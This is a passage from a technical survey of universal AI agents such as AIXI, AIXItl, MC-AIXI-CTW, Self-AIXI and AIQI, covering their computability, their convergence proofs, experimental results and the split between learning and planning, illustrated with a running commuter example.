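Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to Kalai and Lehrer's original question. In a repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players come to play almost as they would in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care little about later rounds end up showing each side about half the time, although nothing requires them to randomise. When the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues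 prove convergence for Thompson sampling rather than for Bayes-optimal agents, which may explore too little.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, though one can't tell how close any given guess is. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than any result proved for AIXI itself, and they recommend the reflective version as an approach to embeddedness. They say its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

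In joint AIXI, the programs that predict the agent's actions are less powerful than the procedure that chooses them. Reflective oracles make the two equally powerful. They also give Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, consistent beliefs about itself. But predicting an action is still different from choosing one, because the reflective agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

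### Similar agents as evidence about each other

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are designed to use their own actions as evidence. Their hypotheses are "universes", each a program for everything that happens, including what the agent does. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth. The argument for using actions as evidence is that agents are often alike, perhaps because developers copied them from one base model or because they found the same solution to a similar task, so an agent's own choice is informative about what the others will do.

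Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The reward for defecting is 1 higher whatever the other copy does, so an agent that treats its choice as an intervention defects, and both copies get 1. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability p values cooperating at 3p and defecting at p + 4(1 − p), so it prefers to cooperate when p is above 2/3.

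The universal prior gives such beliefs some extra weight, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. It also proves that these agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it.

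This settles the twins' game in favour of cooperation, but the kitten problem remains. An agent that learns from the townspeople that crossing is correlated with an open bridge, and classes itself as similar to them, could treat its own crossing as evidence that the bridge is open, and so decide to cross. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the similarity is real. The townspeople cross because they know the bridge is open, and the agent doesn't know this. Two copies of a program with the same inputs do have the same grounds for their choice.

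These agents use a single model to predict both their percepts and their actions. To choose an action, they must still plan with the model's predictions or use a policy trained on the results of such planning.

### Acting by continuing a pattern

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, removes that step. Each of his hypotheses is a program p that generates a whole interaction, both actions and observations. Rewards have no special status and are just one kind of observation. The agent learns from the observations only:

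w(p | h) = w(p) · Π νₚ(oₖ | h₍ₖ₎, aₖ) / Σ_q w(q) · Π ν_q(oₖ | h₍ₖ₎, aₖ)

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the history before step k, νₚ(oₖ | h₍ₖ₎, aₖ) is the probability that program p gave to the observation at that step, and Π multiplies these probabilities over all steps so far. The product omits the probabilities that p gave to the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter's compromise mixture uses the same update.

The programs' predictions about actions have a different use. To act, the agent draws a program at random according to these weights and does what that program would do next:

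P(a | h) = Σ w(p | h) · νₚ(a | h)

Unlike a Thompson sampler, the agent doesn't then work out the best policy. It plans only if the program it has drawn contains a planner.

Not counting actions as evidence prevents a habit from reinforcing itself. Suppose two programs predict the same observations, but under one the newcomer crosses the bridge on 90% of mornings and under the other on 10%. Both start with a weight of 1/2. If actions counted as evidence, one crossing would raise the first program's weight to 0.9 and a second would raise it to about 0.99, though the newcomer had learned nothing about which habit was better. Under Ortega's rule, both weights stay at 1/2.

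The agent therefore can't learn how to behave from its own actions and has to learn from other people's, which it receives as observations. Suppose the newcomer walks behind a neighbour each morning, and at the fork a coin toss decides whether the newcomer sees which way the neighbour turns or has to choose alone. Seeing the neighbour turn counts as evidence, as it did when it raised the probability of an open bridge to 0.88. When the newcomer has to choose, Ortega compares that choice with the one the neighbour would have made.

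His main theorem limits the total difference between the two. Let Dₜ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the neighbour's action probabilities and the agent's on the t-th occasion when the agent has to choose. Then

Σₜ E[Dₜ] ≤ r · ln(1/w(μ))

where μ is the program that really generates the world's side of the interaction, and r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent has to choose. If μ takes 100 bits and the coin is fair, r is 1 and the total is at most about 69. If the neighbour's behaviour has no randomness, the expected number of wrong turns over an infinite life is then also at most 69. If the agent has to choose nine times out of ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 624.

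The proof starts with the mornings when the neighbour's turns are visible. The universal mixture is then predicting observations, and its total loss is at most ln(1/w(μ)), for the same reason as in Solomonoff's theorem. The proof then uses the coin toss to extend this limit to the mornings when the newcomer has to choose. Because the toss depends only on what the newcomer has already seen, those mornings are no harder, on average, than comparable mornings when they watch.

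The guarantee fails if the coin is biased towards hiding the neighbour's more unusual turns, or if the newcomer can tell in advance when they will have to choose. In the second case, the newcomer could predict the neighbour perfectly on the mornings when they watch and have no idea what to do on the others. The agent is also not computable, and by an argument like Putnam's, no computable replacement could succeed in every computable interaction.

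Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee high reward or safety. A newcomer who follows a neighbour with a bad route will learn the bad route. Ortega shows that the same agent could learn any computable behaviour, including optimal planning for finite-horizon problems, but only if the world provides suitable examples.

Of these proposals, Ortega's comes closest to making prediction and action one process. The agent uses the same probabilities to predict what another agent will do and to choose its own action. Its history must still separate actions from observations, because the update works only if the agent keeps track of which entries are its own actions.

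## Computable approximations and the return of separate parts

AIXI's mixture includes every program, so an agent that runs on a real computer can implement only part of the equation. Engineers can restrict the mixture, the planning or both, and each restriction weakens the agent in a different way.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program could compute AIXI's action for every history. Then a computable environment could run this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. Because this environment is computable, AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI's estimate of its own value becomes accurate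 along the path it takes, so here the estimate falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But departing has an expected value of at least w, because this environment is consistent with every percept so far and gives a reward of 1 forever after a departure. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Some incomputable functions are closer to computable than others. Leike and Hutter think that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, as some reflective oracles are, because one can then stop the approximating program at any time and use its latest guess. In 2003 Hutter wrote that AIXI's actions were approximable in this sense, though extremely slowly. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to this.

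Ties are one obstacle to making AIXI limit-computable. If the bus and the bicycle have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of the two can keep changing places forever, so its choice never settles. Accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best allows the choice to settle. The other obstacle is the original definition of value for an agent with an infinite life, which counts only futures that never end. It therefore favours an action that gives a reward of 0.01 and no further reward in a world that goes on forever over one that gives a reward of 1 just before the world ends. Counting every reward the agent collects, whether or not the world goes on, corrects this and also makes the value easier to compute. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit-computable.

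The same analysis covers AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment. If the environment and the discounting are both computable, an ordinary program can find an action whose value is within ε of the best and confirm that it has done so. The mixture therefore makes AIXI incomputable. Planning in a known environment can still take impractically long.

### AIXItl: searching over whole agents

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits programs to l bits in length and t computing steps per action. He first considered keeping AIXI's equation and mixing only over environments within those limits. This agent takes about 2^l times as long as a brute-force planner that knows its environment. Hutter rejected it because a brute-force planner is a poor standard to match. A chess program that searches every line of play, for example, is very weak if it has to move in a reasonable time.

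AIXItl therefore searches over complete agents. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a program that always output a huge estimate would always have its action chosen, AIXItl admits only programs whose estimates are proven never to exceed the program's true value under ξ.

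Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of length l_P, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they concern, discarding any longer than l bits. Then, in every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history, cuts off any that exceed t computation steps and sets their number to 0, and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest number. The chosen program can change from cycle to cycle. Hutter proves that AIXItl's number is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the length and time limits and has a short enough proof.

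The time per action is of order t · 2^l. A limit of 100 bits, roughly enough to store a twelve-letter word, allows about 10^30 programs. If each ran for a billionth of a second, one action would take some 40 trillion years. The setup takes even longer, of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

The guarantee also has gaps. A good program may have no short proof of its value, or no proof at all. And because the selected program can change at every step, a program may have to continue from another program's plan, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

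AIXItl goes through a long preparation before it is used, but this isn't training, because it consists entirely of logic and involves no data. AIXItl learns about its environment only afterwards. It also has no separate parts for modelling and planning, since each candidate program can combine the two in any way. AIXItl is so slow because it tries every possible division of the work instead of fixing one in advance.

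AIXI's definition takes no account of computation, as Hutter's example of a coded message shows. Common public-key codes rely on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Given the number and an encrypted message, AIXI needs hardly any further data to read the message, because the decoding rule has a short description. But following the rule requires finding the factors, which can take an impractically long time. AIXI uses data as efficiently as possible, but a real agent has limited computation as well as limited data.

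### A mixture that a computer can evaluate

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first approximation of AIXI that could learn and act at a practical speed. They divided AIXI's equation into the expectimax search, which they called "planning", and the mixture over programs, which they called "learning". They replaced the search with Monte Carlo tree search and the mixture with context tree weighting, both existing algorithms. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

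Context tree weighting predicts a string one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are trees that use the most recent bits to select the counter that predicts the next bit. The simplest tree has no branches and a single counter. A tree that branches once has two counters, one for bits that follow a 0 and one for bits that follow a 1. Deeper trees use bits from further back. A counter that has recorded *a* zeros and *b* ones gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being a 1.

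Suppose the bus has alternated between on time and late for seven mornings, starting and ending on time. The first morning serves only as context for the second. Over the next six, the tree without branches has counted three late buses and three punctual ones, and it gives that sequence a probability of 5/1024. In the tree with one branch, the counter for mornings after a punctual bus has recorded three late buses, and the counter for mornings after a late bus has recorded three punctual ones. Each counter gives its three results a probability of 5/16, so the tree gives the whole sequence a probability of 25/256, twenty times the other tree's figure. If the two trees started with equal weights, the one with a branch now has a weight of 20/21. The branched tree gives a late bus tomorrow a probability of 7/8 and the other tree gives it 1/2, so the weighted average is 6/7.

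This is the same Bayesian updating as in AIXI, over a far smaller class. The prior also has the same form. Each tree has a binary code that describes its shape, and its starting weight is 2^(−length of the code), so trees with more branches start with less weight.

The class is still too large to go through tree by tree. With five bits of context there are already 458,330 trees, and Veness and colleagues used between 32 and 96 bits. But the trees share most of their branches, so one large tree with a counter at every node can stand in for all of them. The algorithm works out a probability P for the bits seen at each node n:

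P(n) = ½ · C(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

C(n) is the probability given by the node's own counter, and n0 and n1 are the two nodes below it. The first term covers all trees that stop at n, and the second covers all trees that branch there. At the bottom level, P equals C. The value at the top is the exact mixture over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows with the depth of the context rather than with the number of trees.

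A percept usually has several bits, and the version used in the experiments gives each bit position its own tree. Actions are part of the context but never change a counter, so the approximation keeps AIXI's rule that an agent's own action is not evidence about its environment.

Like the commuter's table of posterior weights, the counters depend only on the history, so the agent could rebuild them from a diary before every action. Rebuilding would take longer as the diary grew, whereas updating stored counters takes the same time at every step. AIXI's definition allows either method, but an agent with limited time has to store the counters and update them.

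### Sampling the future

In one test problem, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and each action and percept together take 11 bits. A full expectimax tree eight steps deep could therefore have 2^88 branches, about 3 × 10^26. Veness and colleagues instead simulated 500 futures per action.

Each simulation starts from the present and follows the part of the tree that earlier simulations have built. It draws percepts at random from the mixture and chooses actions by a score, which is an action's average reward so far plus a bonus for having few trials. After 100 simulations, an action with 10 trials gets a bonus three times as large as one with 90. The search therefore tries promising actions most often but never permanently drops any. When a simulation reaches a point that none has visited before, it adds that point to the tree and continues with random actions up to the horizon. It then uses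 the total reward to update the averages at every point it passed through. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the averages converge to the exact expectimax values. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

Whether this is still AIXI-style planning depends on what happens to the model during a simulation. In MC-AIXI-CTW, each imagined percept changes the counters exactly as a real one would, so later percepts in the same simulation come from the updated model. When the simulation ends, the program undoes every change in reverse order. In the cheese maze, 500 simulations of eight steps produce 4,000 imagined percepts for each real one, so almost all of the agent's updating happens during planning.

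Leaving out those updates would be faster, but the agent would then plan like the frozen planner and assign no value to information. Even with the updates, it can plan too few steps ahead. Suppose the newcomer has never tried the bridge and uses one counter for it, which starts at a probability of 1/2. One success would raise this to 3/4, and one failure would lower it to 1/4. The main road still gives 0.6 with certainty. With three mornings left, trying the bridge first is worth 1.86, against 1.8 for the main road.

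With two mornings left, trying the bridge is worth only 1.175, against 1.2 for the main road. An agent that always looks two steps ahead will make this comparison every morning and always take the main road, however many mornings remain. MC-AIXI-CTW has this weakness because it could look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem. Veness and colleagues therefore added a separate exploration rule, which made the agent take random actions with a probability that declined over time. AIXI needs no such rule because its exploration follows from the plan.

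### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

The agent faced nine problems, starting each without knowing the rules. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold gives +30, but the agent starts on a chair, can listen usefully only while seated, and has to stand up before opening a door. The other problems included small mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

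For eight of the problems, Veness and colleagues reported how much experience and search the agent needed to play almost optimally. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then imagines only random moves. The last two columns compare the average reward per step under the two planners, with the same model and the same number of simulations:

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Tree search | Simpler planner |
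|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
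| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In most rows the simpler planner does nearly as well, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their choice of problems, where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The exception is Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner's −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening forever. Standing up is worthwhile only if the agent then opens the right door, so a planner that simulates random moves afterwards will usually miss the value of standing up.

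The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It sensed only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and the smell of food. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and with more simulations.

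Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree, from 1996, and Active-LZ, from 2010. Both older methods learn a model from the history but choose actions from stored estimates of value, without searching at each step. MC-AIXI-CTW equalled or beat each method on every problem they tested it on. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and couldn't handle noughts and crosses because it had to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but slowed down as its experience grew. Both needed less computation per action than MC-AIXI-CTW, at least on small problems.

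The experiments had a "model learning" phase, with random exploration, and a "model evaluation" phase of 5,000 steps without it. In noughts and crosses, the agent was still choosing about 61% of its moves at random after half a million steps, so its score during learning would have been a poor measure of how well it could play. The random exploration thus made it useful to bring back a split like the one between training and deployment, though nothing in the context trees requires it.

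Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because the trees would have to be far too large. They proved that the mixture's predictions converge in environments where the next percept depends, by fixed rules, on a limited number of recent steps. These environments are a small part of what AIXI's prior covers.

### Programs as models, and a search that finds their errors

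Later work has mostly enlarged the set of models. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes an agent that can add new models to its mixture while it runs, for example from a human expert, and drop old ones. Its test problems included controlling an epidemic on a large contact network.

Other researchers have returned to programs as hypotheses. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) notes that listing all programs that might explain some data takes too much computation to be practical, so its agent has a large language model write the candidates. The paper describes this as amortised search, because the language model proposes likely programs directly instead of searching through the alternatives. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) also use programs written by a language model, but combine them by multiplying their weighted predictions,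 whereas AIXI averages them. From a few observations, their method produced models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge that a planner could use, including on unseen levels. Like AIXI, both methods plan with programs as hypotheses, but they get plausible programs from a language model instead of the universal prior.

An approximate model also causes trouble that exact AIXI doesn't have. Suppose a model learned from the records of commuters who nearly always took the main road. Its predictions for the bridge could be badly wrong and hardly affect its average error. A planner, however, compares the two routes, and if the model is too optimistic about the bridge, the planner will go there. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies this effect for any model that approximates a Bayesian mixture. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1,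 the error in a plan's estimated value is at most

δ + √(½ · ln 2 · c · η)

Here η is the model's extra prediction loss in bits on its training data, as in Li and Teng's work. The number c is a limit on how much more often the plan reaches a situation than the training data did, and δ is the probability that the plan exceeds that limit. If η is 0.001 bits and c is 10, the second term is about 0.06. But if the plan is certain to cross a bridge that never appears in the data, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Suwandi proves that neither term can be removed.

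AIXI can also be wrong about the bridge, as it is under a dogmatic prior, but its plan is still the best one given its beliefs. An approximate agent can fail even by that standard, because its search and its model are separate, and the search can settle on exactly those plans for which the model's predictions differ from those of the mixture it is supposed to approximate.

### Dividing a limited budget

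In MC-AIXI-CTW, the computation time per action is roughly proportional to the product of the number of simulations, the horizon, the context depth, and the number of bits in a percept. If the time is fixed, doubling the context depth to get a richer model means halving either the number of simulations or the horizon. AIXI's equation has no such trade-off because it has no term for computation time.

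No single division of effort between learning and search suits every problem. Kuhn poker took five million steps of experience, but only a tenth of a second of search per action with a two-step horizon. Extended Tiger took a hundredth of the experience but more than a hundred times as much search per action. An agent tuned for one would waste most of its effort on the other, and a designer has to choose the settings before the agent has learned which kind of problem it faces.

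Veness and colleagues found that 1,000 simulations per action were enough for good play on most of the eight problems. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, needs no search because it predicts its own future reward directly, without simulating its environment or planning ahead.

Limited computation therefore splits learning and planning, which AIXI defines as a single process, into separate algorithms with their own settings and ways of failing, though the search still has to query and update the model thousands of times per action. Limited computation alone doesn't separate training from deployment, because the context trees can keep learning from every percept as long as the agent runs.

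An agent can also use learning within its planning. In a further experiment, Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting to predict which actions the search would choose, and replaced the random moves at the end of each simulation with these predictions. This improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze, and they saw similar results on the other problems they tried. The agent was now learning from its earlier searches as well as from its environment, and could use what it learned in later searches.

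## Universal agents that replace planning with learning

AIXI works through its whole tree of possible futures before each action, then starts again after the next percept. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues called this wasteful because the agent discards the work it put into the previous plan. An agent that remembered the conclusions of its planning would need to plan less, and might eventually need to plan hardly at all.

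### Storing the results of a search

Game-playing programs already work partly in this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2018 program for chess, shogi and Go, has a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. A tree search starts from these probabilities and looks ahead, which usually gives a better ranking of the moves. The program then adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities are closer to the search's ranking, which gives the next search a better starting point. MuZero, from 2020, does the same but learns a model of the game from play instead of being given the rules.

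After enough rounds of this, the network's first guess is close to what an earlier version needed a long search to find. Catt and colleagues describe such programs as predicting their own improvements. They point out that the method succeeded in practice with little theory about whether it leads to optimal behaviour, and they designed a universal agent, Self-AIXI, to study the question.

### Self-AIXI

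Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. If ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after the history h, then

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Whenever the agent acts, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the policies that gave the action a high probability, so the agent's actions are evidence about its own habits. The weights of the possible environments change only with percepts, because the agent's actions are not evidence about the environment.

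Leaving out discounting, Self-AIXI values an action as follows:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)]

V(h) = Σₐ ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

The first line is the same as AIXI's. In the second, AIXI takes the maximum over its possible next actions, while Self-AIXI averages over the actions it expects to take. Self-AIXI then performs the action with the highest Q, so its calculation contains only one maximum, at the present step.

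The best action is always at least as good as the average one, so each choice matches or improves on what the agent predicted it would do. The choice then enters the history, and ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour. The next choice can improve on it again. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts its value estimates slightly after every step, and adds that the agent must still explore enough to learn about its environment.

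Self-AIXI still has to consider the future, but an average is much easier to estimate than nested, alternating averages and maxima. One can simulate the self-model acting in the environment model many times and average the results. If values lie between 0 and 1, ten thousand simulations give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many branches the tree of possible futures has.

The drawback is that the agent values information only if it expects to use it. Suppose the newcomer has two mornings left, the bridge is open with probability 0.45, and the main road is worth 0.6. If the bridge works on the first morning, they expect to cross it again on the second with probability q. In every other case, they expect to take the main road on the second morning. Trying the bridge first is then worth 1.05 + 0.18q, compared with 1.2 for the main road. The 0.18 is the value of information from the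 earlier calculation, here multiplied by q.

The newcomer therefore tries the bridge only if q is above 5/6. In fact, they would certainly cross again after a success, because on the last morning they take the better route. AIXI's equation includes that response from the start, whereas Self-AIXI has to learn that it would respond this way.

### What the convergence proof needed

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI. If V\* is the highest value any policy can have under ξ, and S is Self-AIXI's policy, their main result is that

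E[V\*(ξ; h) − V(S; ξ, h)] → 0

where the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. They chose this target because stricter kinds of optimality are beyond AIXI itself, and agents that achieve them tend to get themselves destroyed.

The proof assumes that S is one of the policies in the agent's mixture. The agent's predictions of its own actions then become accurate, for the same reason that a Bayesian mixture comes to predict an environment it contains. Once the agent acts as it predicted, choosing the best action gains almost nothing over the average in V(h). β denotes the remaining one-step gain.

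Reaching AIXI's performance requires a further condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". The agent's expected shortfall after the worst action it could take must be at most 1 + α times its expected shortfall after the action it chooses. The total shortfall is then less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, α is 0.05 and β is 0.001, the bound is about 0.018. If α rises to 0.12, the bound no longer applies.

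Catt and colleagues did not prove either assumption. They left it to future work to find an interesting class of policies that contains S. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using reflective oracles, which let a program consistently predict programs as powerful as itself. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second assumption would hold except in some exotic cases. They also proved that Self-AIXI inherits AIXI's self-optimising property, but only if its self-model is already nearly as good as the policies that show the property to be achievable. They knew of no interesting case that met this condition.

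### How a self-model can hold an agent back

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture with an environment that can be restated as the newcomer's commute. Their employer runs a minibus, which gives a reward of 0.85 every morning, but anyone who misses it once permanently loses their seat. Cycling gives 0 on the first morning of an unbroken run and 1 on each morning after that. With future rewards discounted by 10% a day, always taking the minibus has a value of 0.85 and always cycling has a value of 0.9.

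AIXI would cycle. A newcomer who reasons like Self-AIXI may know all these facts and still take the minibus, if they expect to be back at the bus stop the morning after their first bike ride. They would then have neither a seat nor a run of cycling, so they value the bike ride at 0. They take the minibus, which confirms their prediction about themselves, and they do the same the next day.

The newcomer's choice can depend on whether they update that prediction on the action they are considering. Wyeth and colleagues noticed that one of Catt and colleagues' formulas omits this update, probably by mistake. Suppose the newcomer gives a weight of 0.9 to always taking the minibus and 0.1 to always cycling. Without the update, a bicycle ride is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With it, a single bicycle ride rules out the minibus habit, so the ride is worth 0.9 and the newcomer cycles. Wyeth and colleagues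 describe the version without the update as causal decision theory and the version with it as evidential decision theory, both applied to the agent's own future actions.

The update helps only if the self-model predicts more rides after seeing one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for some universal machines it doesn't predict them, because most of its weight is on policies that go back to the minibus. The agent's model of the environment is accurate with these same machines, so the agent doesn't lack information about bicycles. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since the example can be changed so that the bicycle gives no reward for that many mornings.

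Kim and Lee, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, fix the agent by making it act at random with a small probability τ at every step. Eventually the newcomer cycles by chance and loses the seat. The next morning, cycling gives a reward of 1 immediately and the minibus gives nothing, so even a newcomer who expects to go back to the minibus later will cycle again, and the self-model starts to learn from the new behaviour.

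With this change, Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI's shortfall in the true environment eventually stays below an ε that depends on τ. They still assume that the policy and the environment are in the agent's mixtures, but no longer need the "sensible off-policy" condition. AIXI explores without a separate mechanism, so an agent that gives up AIXI's search needs another source of exploration.

### AIQI

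Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that it learns the value of actions directly from experience without such a model. In 2026, Kim and Lee gave the first proof that a model-free agent can be optimal in general environments. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), keeps a mixture over predictors of its own future reward.

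The quantity it predicts is the return, a discounted sum of the next H rewards:

R = (1 − γ) · [r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step and the sum has H terms. AIQI rounds R down to a multiple of 1/M, so only M different returns are possible.

Suppose γ is 0.5, H is 2 and M is 10. If the newcomer takes the main road on Monday for a reward of 0.6 and crosses the open bridge on Tuesday for a reward of 1, Monday's return is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55, which AIQI rounds down to 0.5. With the same rounding, two mornings on the bridge give 0.7, and two on the main road give 0.4.

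To learn from past returns, AIQI writes them into its history, between each action and the percept that followed it. But returns become known late. On Friday morning, the newcomer can't yet work out Thursday's return, because it includes Friday's reward. AIQI therefore inserts returns only at every Nth step, counting back from the present, with N at least as large as H. If N is 2, the newcomer's diary on Friday has returns next to Monday and Wednesday. On Saturday, they use a second copy of the diary, with returns next to Tuesday and Thursday. Each copy has its own predictor, so AIQI uses N predictors in turn.

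At each step, AIQI then does the following:

1. It takes the copy of the history that belongs to this step and adds one possible action to the end.
2. The predictor gives a probability to each of the M possible returns, and AIQI averages the returns with these probabilities.
3. AIQI repeats this for the other actions and finds the one with the highest average.
4. It takes that action with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random.

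The agent updates its predictors' weights by Bayes' rule only when it observes a return. The predictors take percepts and actions as inputs and do not predict them, just as AIXI takes actions as inputs without predicting them. The agent may well learn that crossing the bridge after rain brings low returns, but it does not predict rain or whether the bridge will be open.

A return also depends on what the newcomer does next. If they start repeating successful crossings, the returns that follow a first crossing go up, and the predictors must adjust to the new behavior. AIQI therefore has the same self-reference as Self-AIXI, though it is less obvious. Its guarantees require its mixture to contain the true probabilities of its returns under its own policy, and that policy depends on the mixture. Reflective oracles provide a suitable class here too.

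### How AIQI comes to act well

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, in every environment for which it has this grain of truth, its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires a horizon H of 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels of return, 104 predictors, and a random action no more than once in a thousand steps.

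The proof has to show that predictions learned along one path are good enough for judging others. AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, so no short detour from its path is very improbable. Predictions that are accurate on average along the path therefore can't be badly wrong on a short detour. The possible error grows with each step of the detour, by a factor of 2,000 if there are two actions and τ is 0.001. The gap between N and H determines how long a detour the proof can cover.

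Once AIQI's predicted returns are accurate, the action it picks is nearly the best one, assuming it follows its usual policy afterwards. If this holds at every point a better policy could reach over the next few dozen steps, that policy can't gain much in total, because discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant.

The guarantee may take a very long time to apply. With the settings above, the proof holds only once the predictors' remaining error has fallen to about 10^−129. AIQI could act well long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

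Kim and Lee derive asymptotic ε-Bayes-optimality from the same result. If AIXI took over late in AIQI's life, with the same history and the same mixture over environments, it would expect to gain at most ε. This is compatible with AIXI being far from optimal in the true environment when it
 acts from the start, which AIQI can't be, because the two agents gather different histories. AIXI's may contain no record of the bridge, whereas AIQI's random actions will have taken it there if the way stays open. Given AIQI's history, what looks best under the mixture comes close to what is best in the true environment.

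Several AIQI agents can also share an environment. If each has a grain of truth about the others, all of them eventually play within ε of the best response to one another.

### Learning from someone else's diary

When AIXI must learn from a history that another policy produced, it can learn to act optimally in every environment of a class if any policy can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes can't do this, even approximately, when some other policy can.

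Their counterexample is a journey with two choices. The newcomer has the diary of the flat's previous tenant. Starting along the road always led to a reward of 0.2. Starting along the towpath led to 1 if the tenant then turned left at the lock and to 0 otherwise. The tenant turned left one time in ten, so the average reward after starting along the towpath was 0.1.

AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts along the road. AIXI learns from the same diary that a left turn at the lock gives a reward of 1, so it plans to take the towpath, as the tenant sometimes did, and then turn left, as the tenant rarely did. AIXI can use its model of the environment to evaluate a new policy, but AIQI's predicted returns apply only to the policy that produced the data. AIQI can't correct its mistake as long as all the data come from the tenant. If it could make its own journeys, a random action would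 eventually put it on the towpath, it would turn left at the lock, and the returns for the towpath would go up.

### Trying both agents on small problems

To test the idea behind Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues took MC-AIXI-CTW and replaced the random actions at the end of each simulated future with a second context tree's predictions of the agent's own actions, much as Veness and colleagues had done in their further experiment. Each agent had 10,000 steps of experience and 500 simulations per action, and the scores are average rewards over the last 2,000 steps:

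| Problem | Random actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker (on a different scale from before) | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the last two as ties. The gains on the other three are large, but each comes from a single run. Both agents use a tree search, so the experiment shows that a self-model makes search more effective, but it doesn't test an agent that doesn't search.

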